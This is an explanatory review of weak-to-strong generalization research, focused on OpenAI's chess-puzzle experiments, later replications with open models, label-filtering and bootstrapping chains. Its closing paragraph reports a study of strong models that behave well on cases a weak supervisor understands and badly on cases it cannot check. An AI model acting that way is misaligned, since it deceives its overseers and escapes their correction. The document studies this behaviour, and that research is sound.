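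The chess results don't fit well with the supervisors' mistakes being either easy to predict or random. Large students should have copied predictable mistakes closely, but agreement with the supervisors fell as student size increased. If the mistakes had been random, large students should have filtered them out and done well, yet they recovered less of the gap.

A mixture might fit better, because a chess label can be wrong in many ways. Suppose the supervisor finds the right move 20% of the time in some type of position. If its other choices are spread evenly over 30 moves, each appears less than 3% of the time, and the right move is by far the most common label. But if it chooses a tempting capture 35% of the time, a student that learns the most common kind of move will learn to capture. A weak supervisor may often favor one kind of wrong move like this on hard puzzles. Nobody has published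 a breakdown of the supervisors' wrong moves, so how often this happened is unknown.

Burns and colleagues also tried adding random noise to real weak labels to make them harder to imitate. Students reproduced the labels less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

### Learning from many weak players

Chess models can become better than every player they learn from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained 50-million-parameter models from scratch on Lichess games by players below a maximum rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500. The one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

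The improvement depended on temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses each move about as often as the players did, so it plays roughly like a player picked at random from the group. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player contributes equally to the data, an ideal model of this kind can't beat the best player in it. Near temperature 0, the model in effect takes a majority vote among the players.

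Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise play one particular mistake. If each player's mistake is different, the best move gets 40% of their combined choices and each mistake gets 20%, so the most common choice is correct. If all three make the same mistake, it gets 60%, and the most common choice is wrong.

The players therefore have to make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the maximum rating rose. They suggest that this is why the 1500 model didn't improve on its players. In their account, a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) gives the same condition, that low temperature removes errors only if they are uncorrelated.

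Each of OpenAI's chess students learned from one supervisor rather than from thousands of players. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can also beat a single expert, but their proof assumes that the expert's mistakes are completely random. OpenAI's supervisors chose moves at temperature 0, which involves no randomness, so their wrong labels were the moves they ranked highest.

This suggests a reason for the falling PGR. The amount of random error in the labels depends on the supervisor, not the student. If students improved mainly by filtering out that error, a large student would gain little more than a small one, and its higher ceiling would lower its PGR.

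However, OpenAI's students already knew chess from pretraining, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models learned it entirely from the players' games. A student that can find good moves by itself has another way to beat its supervisor. A shortage of random errors also doesn't explain why some students did worse after finetuning than before.

Using several supervisors might help if their mistakes differ. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) proposes this for image recognition, with supervisors that specialize in different kinds of image. It starts from the premise that a single supervisor gives a good PGR when its accuracy is close to the student's ceiling, but a limited one when its accuracy is far below it. A wide gap can therefore limit PGR even when the model only has to classify an image.

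### Playing at the supervisor's level

Weak labels might also teach a student how well to play. A model trained on human games has to predict moves by players of very different strength, so it helps to work out how good the players are. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found that small chess models do this, even when trained only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. Using the larger model's internal activity, a simple classifier could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a model with random weights.

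This estimate affects how well the model plays. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, the larger model scored 69.6% from the normal starting position but only 16.7% when the game began with 20 random moves. The classifier classified 99.4% of games with random openings as being between low-rated players, so the model may have been continuing what looked like a bad game.

Karvonen then took the average difference between the model's internal activity in high-rated and low-rated games and added it to that activity as the model played. After random openings, the model's score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, so it had been able to play much better than it did. In normal games, subtracting the difference lowered the score from 69.6% to 11.9%.

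Finetuning on a weak supervisor's moves could similarly teach a large student that the moves in these puzzles come from a poor player. The puzzles may already suggest a weak game, because each one starts just after a player has made a mistake. The student could then play at about the supervisor's level without making the same mistakes in the same positions. This would explain why accuracy stays flat while agreement falls in the table above, and how a student could fall below its zero-shot accuracy.

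The main objection is that OpenAI included only games by players rated 1800 or higher in pretraining. The students had therefore seen much less weak play than Karvonen's models, and may not have learned to imitate it. His models were also much smaller, with only 25 and 50 million parameters. Random moves are also a much cruder sign of weakness than a small model's attempts at a puzzle. No one has looked for a shift in playing level in a student trained on weak moves.

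A result on the language tasks makes hidden ability a little more plausible. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on weak labels, then used correct answers to train a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the base models and 82% for full finetuning on correct answers. Finetuning on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the models' internal activity, even though the models' own answers were less accurate. It is unknown whether the same is true on chess.

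### Theories of when a student beats its supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's, and each model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

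In the geometric proof, each function the student could learn is a point in a region without dents or holes. The true function is inside this region, and the supervisor is outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

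The conditions are strict:

- The task is to predict a number, and training minimizes squared error.
- The set of functions available to the student is convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of two of its members. This holds if only the last layer of the network is trained.
- The set contains the true function.
- The student has enough data to find the best fit to the weak labels.

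A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues relaxes the last two conditions but adds some error terms. In their experiments, which included predicting properties of molecules, the gain closely matched the misfit.

If the student can represent the truth exactly, its ceiling has zero error. The inequality then implies that PGR, measured in squared error, is at least the misfit divided by the supervisor's error. With a fixed supervisor, more disagreement therefore guarantees a higher PGR. On chess, larger students disagreed more and had a lower PGR, so the theorem can't describe those results.

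The chess experiments don't meet the conditions of Charikar and colleagues' theorem, because the students chose moves instead of predicting numbers and OpenAI trained the whole network. With squared error, under the theorem's conditions, any disagreement with the supervisor moves the student toward the truth, but a chess student can disagree with its supervisor and still be wrong. Charikar and colleagues discuss this limit and note that for classification, the type of disagreement may matter as well as the amount.

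*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* looks at disagreement between supervisor and student before training. Less similar pairs tended to show larger gains, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, as the correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student.

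The researchers also asked where the gains came from. Students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model got right, which the researchers attribute to the students' own knowledge. Students also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the ceiling model got wrong, and the researchers conclude that students learned things from the supervisor that the ceiling model didn't know. Some of that 42.2% could be luck, since each question has two choices and a second ceiling model would probably not fail on exactly the same ones.

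A model like GPT-4 probably can't learn much about chess from a very small supervisor, because the supervisor is likely to solve few puzzles that GPT-4's ceiling model misses. In the language experiments, the supervisors were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the students were before training. On chess, some large students were probably already more accurate than their supervisors before training, so any gain had to come from the students' own knowledge.

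The study shows only a correlation between model differences and gains, so it can't establish that the differences cause the gains. Taken alone, this result would also wrongly predict large gains when a tiny supervisor trains GPT-4 on chess, since the two presumably make very different mistakes.

### Could the students have trained for too long?

On reward modeling and the language tasks, Burns and colleagues saw large students improve at first and then get worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. On reward modeling, when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the decline often began well before the end of the first pass through the data. The chess students trained for five passes without early stopping. If large students also peak early on chess, their final scores would understate how well they can learn from weak labels, especially when the gap is wide.

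Some theory supports this. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a result by Medvedev and colleagues for a simplified type of neural network, in which early stopping is essential when the student is much wider than its supervisor. Similarly, in their own analysis of linear models, a student with more parameters than training examples can beat its supervisor only if a penalty on large weights is strong enough to limit how closely the student fits the labels, and in some cases no penalty is enough.

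Moniri and Hassani also describe how a student could learn the easy, task-specific part of a problem from its supervisor and retain what it learned about the hard part in pretraining. In their model, finetuning changes the student's first layer in a single step. OpenAI's chess students had about 7,800 updates, which gave them far more opportunity to lose what they had learned in pretraining. In the easy-puzzle experiments, models got worse on the hardest puzzles even though all their labels were correct, which suggests that this can happen.

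Overtraining doesn't easily explain the agreement results, though. A student that had overfitted to its supervisor should agree with it more, but the largest students agreed with it least. They may still have copied more mistakes at the end of training than earlier. Burns and colleagues also tried several standard ways to limit overfitting, including stronger weight decay and dropout, and found no significant improvement, but they don't say whether they tried them on chess.

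### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Some of the most useful checks need no new training. OpenAI could take the test puzzles that each supervisor got wrong and count how often the student chose the same wrong move, a different wrong move, or the right one. Comparing these counts with those for the base model and the ceiling model would show which mistakes came from the weak labels. If students had copied their supervisor, they would share many more of its wrong moves than the base model did. If they had only learned to play at a lower level, they would make more mistakes than the base model, but most would differ from the supervisor's.

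Scoring the students at several points during training would test whether overtraining is the cause. If it is, large students should peak early and then decline, and PGR should fall much less with student size when it is calculated from each student's best score.

One could test the effect of predictable mistakes by replacing each of the supervisor's wrong moves with a random incorrect legal move, so that the same puzzles stay mislabeled. If PGR then stopped falling with student size, the cause would be the supervisor's particular wrong moves. If it still fell, the cause might be the lack of correct labels on hard puzzles. One could test that by spreading the same number of errors at random over easy and hard puzzles.

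Having several supervisors of the same size each label part of the training set could test whether more varied mistakes help the student. The supervisors would probably need different pretraining data, since copies of one base model might predict the same wrong moves even after separate finetuning.

If a student plays worse after training on weak moves but keeps its ability, the drop should be easy to reverse. Researchers could test this by briefly training the student on a few hundred correct answers and training a base model on the same answers for comparison. If the student quickly rose to near its ceiling, it must still have had the ability. Karvonen's method of adding a high-skill signal to the model's internal activity would test this more directly and wouldn't need correct puzzle answers.

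Another test would be to replace the list of moves in the prompt with the list of pieces that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used, which removes most clues to the players' strength. Training the same students on both formats would show whether those clues matter. Each format would need its own supervisor and ceiling model, because OpenAI's base models learned chess from lists of moves and might perform worse on lists of pieces.

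## Have later experiments reproduced the chess results?

Nobody has published a repeat of OpenAI's chess experiment with comparable models. In the closest test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained open models on Lichess puzzles. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was mostly high in one family of models and didn't fall steadily as student size increased, but in the other family it was much lower for the larger students. Bootstrapping helped on chess again, though only slightly unless the researchers also filtered the labels. In mathematics, a different multi-step method did slightly worse than a single step.

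Outsiders can't easily repeat the original runs, because OpenAI hasn't released the base models and its public code leaves out chess. EleutherAI repeated only the language part of the study with open models.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) reports that PGR on chess puzzles fell as students grew and that bootstrapping helped, but it adds no independent evidence because it doesn't document its chess runs. It doesn't give the size of any chess supervisor or the chess accuracy of any model. Several of its numbers match OpenAI's, such as a rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the confidence loss. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama write that they used the GPT-4 family through OpenAI's public interface and replaced the models' output layers, but Somerstep and colleagues, who finetuned OpenAI models for *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong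 generalization*, had no access to the weights and couldn't change the loss function.

Zhang and colleagues trained their own chess models, some of which outplayed everyone in their training data. But those models learned from human games, not from a weaker model, and there was no ceiling model, so their results can't be compared on performance gap recovered (PGR).

### A test with open models

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used two families of openly released base models, Qwen3 from Alibaba and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. The smallest model in each family was the supervisor. The Qwen3 supervisor has 0.6 billion (0.6B) parameters and its largest student has 14B, while the OLMo 2 supervisor has 1B and its largest student has 13B.

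- **Supervisors:** 10,000 puzzles with correct moves.
- **Students:** 50,000 other puzzles with the supervisor's moves, in a single pass.
- **Ceiling models:** 50,000 puzzles with correct moves, also in a single pass.

The prompt lists the pieces and their squares, and the model writes one move, which counts as correct if it matches the move Lichess lists. Without finetuning, every model scored 0%. The base models often failed to write a valid move, so the supervisors needed brief training before they could produce usable labels.

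The researchers measure success by "recovery". Like the measure Hase and colleagues used, it takes the untrained model's score as the baseline instead of the supervisor's. The untrained score here is zero, so recovery is the student's accuracy divided by the ceiling's. It therefore counts accuracy the supervisor already had. A 13B student that exactly matched the OLMo supervisor's 28.5% would have a recovery of 52% but a PGR of zero.

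The PGRs in this table are therefore recalculated from the published accuracies with OpenAI's formula. All the students trained on unfiltered moves from their weak supervisors, as in naive finetuning.

| Supervisor | Student | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Published recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | 0.6B | 10.6% | 14.9% | 71.1% | 46% |
| | 1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 96.1% | 94% |
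| | 4B | 27.0% | 36.3% | 74.4% | 68% |
| | 8B | 33.7% | 37.0% | 91.1% | 89% |
| | 14B | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95.5% | 95% |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | 1B | 34.7% | 37.7% | 92.0% | 67% |
| | 7B | 37.0% | 52.9% | 69.9% | 35% |
| | 13B | 38.3% | 54.5% | 70.3% | 38% |

The Qwen results differ sharply from OpenAI's. In the Qwen experiments, accuracy rose with every increase in student size, and the largest student came within two points of its ceiling. In OpenAI's study, the smallest supervisors produced students with PGRs close to zero and nearly flat accuracy curves.

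The OLMo results are closer to the 2023 pattern. The 13B student's accuracy was only 3.6 points higher than the 1B student's, while the ceiling rose by almost 17 points. PGR fell by nearly half between the 1B and 7B students, then barely changed. But the 1B student is the same size as its supervisor, and two larger students are too few to establish a trend.

The supervisor's 6.9% score is also a doubtful measure of how accurate the Qwen labels were. In a separate test, the researchers kept 16.1% of a large pool of the supervisor's moves and found that fewer than 10% of those were wrong. At least 14.5% of the whole pool must therefore have been right, about twice the reported accuracy. The pool may have contained easier puzzles than the test set. Using 14.5% as the supervisor's score would change the PGRs for the four larger students to 89%, 57%, 85% and 93%, which still don't fall steadily.

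### Why the Qwen students did so well

A student trained on labels that are nearly all wrong can almost match a model trained on correct ones. The most likely explanation is that much of the training taught the models the answer format. A base model that fails to write valid moves scores zero regardless of its chess ability, but it can learn the format even from bad moves. The student could then use what it had learned about chess in pretraining.

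The researchers' tests with fewer training puzzles fit this explanation. With correct labels, the 4B model scored 4.0% after 5,000 puzzles, 28.4% after 10,000, 38.7% after 25,000, and 36.3% after 50,000. One would expect such a sudden jump, followed by little or no improvement, if the model first had to learn the format. Training students on random legal moves would be a useful control. If a 14B student still scored close to 38%, the supervisor's chess ability would have contributed almost nothing.

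OpenAI's base models could already solve puzzles without finetuning, so weak labels could make them worse, which can't happen to a student that starts at zero. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. Every student in the table meets this criterion, but only because the untrained models couldn't do the task in this format.

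The Qwen ceilings are also low, which raises PGR. The 14B model solved only 39.9% of puzzles after training on correct answers, while OLMo's slightly smaller 13B model solved 54.5%. If the Qwen ceiling had been as high as OLMo's, the 14B student's PGR would have been about 66% instead of 95%. But low ceilings can't explain why the students' accuracy kept rising, because accuracy doesn't depend on the ceiling.

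Shorter training may also have helped, because it gave the students less opportunity to learn their supervisors' mistakes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With batches of 128 puzzles, each student had about 390 updates, a twentieth as many as OpenAI's chess students.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) supports this idea with language models that learned to predict text from a smaller teacher's outputs. Students beat their teacher only when the amount of training text was limited. With more text, they got worse again until they matched the teacher, because a larger model can reproduce everything a smaller one does. The result concerns very small and very large amounts of data, so it doesn't show whether five passes over OpenAI's 50,000 puzzles were too much training. Also, the OLMo students had the same short training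 as the Qwen students but recovered much less.

The range of model sizes was far narrower than OpenAI's. The largest Qwen student had about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor. If compute grows with the square of model size, the student used about 540 times as much compute, whereas OpenAI's models differed in compute by up to ten million times. PGR could still fall at wider gaps.

The input format also differs, and a list of pieces gives fewer clues to the players' strength than a list of moves. If OpenAI's students had learned to play at their supervisor's level, this format might weaken the effect. But the format wouldn't explain the difference between Qwen and OLMo, which received the same kind of prompt.

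Label quality doesn't easily explain the difference between the two families, because the OLMo supervisor was about four times as accurate on the test as the Qwen supervisor. The OLMo supervisor's mistakes may have been more consistent, and so easier for a student to learn, while the Qwen supervisor's may have been closer to random. Or the OLMo models may have known more chess, which correct labels brought out and weak labels didn't. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't report how often students chose the same wrong moves as their supervisors, which would help decide between these explanations.

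Finally, the supervisors trained on only 10,000 puzzles, while the students trained on 50,000. A fresh copy of Qwen3-0.6B solved 10.6% of puzzles after training on the 0.6B supervisor's moves, and 14.9% after training on correct moves. Part of the gap between supervisor and ceiling therefore comes from the difference in the amount of training data. In OpenAI's experiment, supervisors and students trained on the same number of puzzles, so the gap reflected differences between the models.

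### Keeping only the moves that look right

The experiment was mainly meant to test the researchers' filter for weak labels, which they call a neural trust function. The filter is a small network trained on puzzles with known answers to predict which moves are right from the supervisor's internal activity. It then scores the supervisor's moves on new puzzles, and the student trains on the 50,000 with the highest scores.

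In a test on 1,000 puzzles, the network gave a correct move a higher score than an incorrect one about 96% of the time when it used this activity from the end of the supervisor's answer. The figure was 74% when it used the activity from the end of the prompt, before the supervisor had written anything. Guessing would give 50%.

The next table compares the filter with naive finetuning and with a simpler filter that keeps the moves the supervisor gave the highest probability. The table leaves out students of the same size as their supervisor.

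| Student | Naive | Highest probability | Trust filter | Ceiling | PGR with trust filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 115% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.9% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 103% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 113% |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 52% |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 50% |

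A PGR above 100% means the student beat the ceiling model. This is possible because the ceiling model trained on random puzzles, while the filter also chose which puzzles the student saw. When the researchers kept the filter's choice of puzzles but gave the 14B model the correct moves, it scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the supervisor's moves. So for this model, most of the advantage over the ceiling came from which puzzles it trained on.

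The filter tends to select easier puzzles, but that doesn't fully explain its success. The researchers also trained students on the supervisor's unfiltered moves for random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the filtered set. Compared with naive finetuning, this easier mix helped the smaller students but not the larger ones. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 24.8% for the 1.7B student and from 27.0% to 29.7% for the 4B student, but fell from 33.7% to 32.7% for the 8B student and from 38.1% to 35.9% for the 14B student.

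The filtered 1.7B, 8B and 14B Qwen students performed significantly better than the ceiling models, while the filtered 4B student and both larger filtered OLMo students performed significantly worse. The significance tests compare answers on the same puzzles and don't account for how much the scores might change if the researchers repeated the training.

The filter's main drawback as a model of human supervision is that it needs correct answers. It ranked a correct move above an incorrect one 76% of the time when trained on 100 solved puzzles, 84% with 1,000, and about 96% with 50,000. Someone with 50,000 solved puzzles could also train the student on them directly, which is how the researchers trained their ceiling models.

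Answers from another subject aren't a good substitute. A filter trained on chess did little better than guessing on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, ranking correct answers above incorrect ones only 56% of the time. Filters could transfer between different sets of multiple-choice questions, though. People supervising a superhuman system might therefore be able to train a filter on problems they can solve and use it on harder ones of the same kind. The chess experiment doesn't test this, because the filter learned from the same mix of Lichess puzzles that it later judged.

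### Bootstrapping on chess again

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested chains, in which each Qwen student became the supervisor of the next larger one. The chains started with the 0.6B supervisor and ended with the 14B student. The table compares students trained in the chains with students trained directly on the 0.6B supervisor's moves.

| | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
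| Naive, direct | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Naive, chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered, direct | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered, chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

The naive chain is the closest repeat of OpenAI's bootstrapping experiment. It beat direct training at all three sizes, but by only one point for the largest student, where OpenAI had found the greatest benefit. A one-point difference could be due to chance. Direct training had also brought this 14B student within two points of its ceiling, which left little to gain. The chain helped most at 4B, where direct training had left the widest gap.

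Filtering made the chain more useful. With filtering, the chain's advantage over direct training grew from 1.5 points at 4B to 4.1 points at 14B, and the final student was 8.2 points more accurate than a 14B model trained on correct labels. The two 14B models trained on the same number of puzzles, but that count excludes the puzzles used for earlier students and filters. They also trained on differently chosen puzzles, so the result doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones in general.

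The filtered chain also offers some evidence that learning from filtered weak labels didn't make its 8B model a worse teacher. That model's student scored 48.2%, compared with 46.1% for a 14B student trained on filtered moves from an 8B supervisor outside the chain. However, the outside supervisor had probably trained on far fewer puzzles.

These chains depend more on correct answers than OpenAI's chain, which used them to train only the first model. Here the filter must also be trained on solved puzzles, and the researchers chose chess for this experiment partly because Lichess has enough puzzles to train filters and students at several steps. Filtering each generation of labels may stop mistakes from passing down the chain, but human supervisors would need to supply correct answers to train the filter.

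### Chains outside chess

Bao and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's bootstrapping result carries over to a newer training method, and found that it didn't. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B to 14B parameters on math problems. They trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. They then used it to train a larger model, which they used to train a still larger one, and so on.

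In this method, called on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token of the student's own solution:

score = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the score is positive and training makes that token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is negative.

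All eight chains ended with lower scores than direct transfer from the 0.5B teacher. The full chain to 14B peaked at 76.8%, compared with 77.7% for direct transfer. At 3B, chaining scored 60.4% and direct transfer 61.4%. At 7B, the chains reached 70.0% to 71.3%, compared with 72.7% for direct transfer. Three of the eight chains used a variant that scores tokens by how reinforcement learning had changed the teacher. The full chain with this variant reached 79.4%, compared with 79.9% for direct transfer.

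Each of these differences is small enough to be chance, with about 6,300 test problems and one run per setting. All eight are in the same direction, which is stronger evidence, although the chains share the same first teacher and so aren't independent. At the very least, bootstrapping produced no sizeable benefit, even though there was room to improve, since a 14B student with a 14B teacher reached 87.3%.

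The 1.5B model in the chain scored 53.0%, compared with 39.8% for the 0.5B teacher, yet its 3B student did slightly worse. Bao and colleagues suggest that each step may pass on only some of what the first teacher learned through reinforcement learning. The result seems to conflict with the simple formula for chains on chess, which assumes that a more accurate supervisor gives its student a better start. That assumption makes sense when students copy answers.

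In another experiment, closer to naive finetuning, Bao and colleagues trained students on solutions written by the 0.5B teacher. A single pass lowered every student to about the teacher's accuracy, and the 14B model lost 32 points. OpenAI similarly found that some chess students did worse after training on weak moves than before. Bao and colleagues didn't test chains with this kind of training, where short steps might have helped more.

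*Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested repeated teaching between models of the same size. An improved model taught a fresh copy of the original model, and the copy averaged 19.44%, compared with 23.15% for its teacher. So improving a model doesn't necessarily make it a better teacher, even for a student of the same size.

Somerstep and colleagues used copied answers in their chain through GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they aimed to teach GPT-4o mini to talk like a pirate without picking up the weak models' factual mistakes. On questions that test truthfulness, another model rated the content of GPT-4o mini's answers between 2.9 and 5.3 out of 10, depending on which weak model started the chain.

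A different method gave content scores of 7.1 to 7.6 on the same questions. The researchers put some weak answers in the strong model's prompt as examples, had it write new answers in the same style, and trained it on the new answers.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* examined whether a strong model might behave well on cases its weak supervisor understands and badly on cases the supervisor doesn't. The researchers measured this with a "deception score" and tried every available model between each weak supervisor and the final student, Mistral-7B. Adding an intermediate model consistently lowered the score, a benefit that accuracy alone wouldn't reveal. They suggest that the intermediate model understands some cases that the weak supervisor doesn't, which leaves fewer where bad behavior would go unnoticed.
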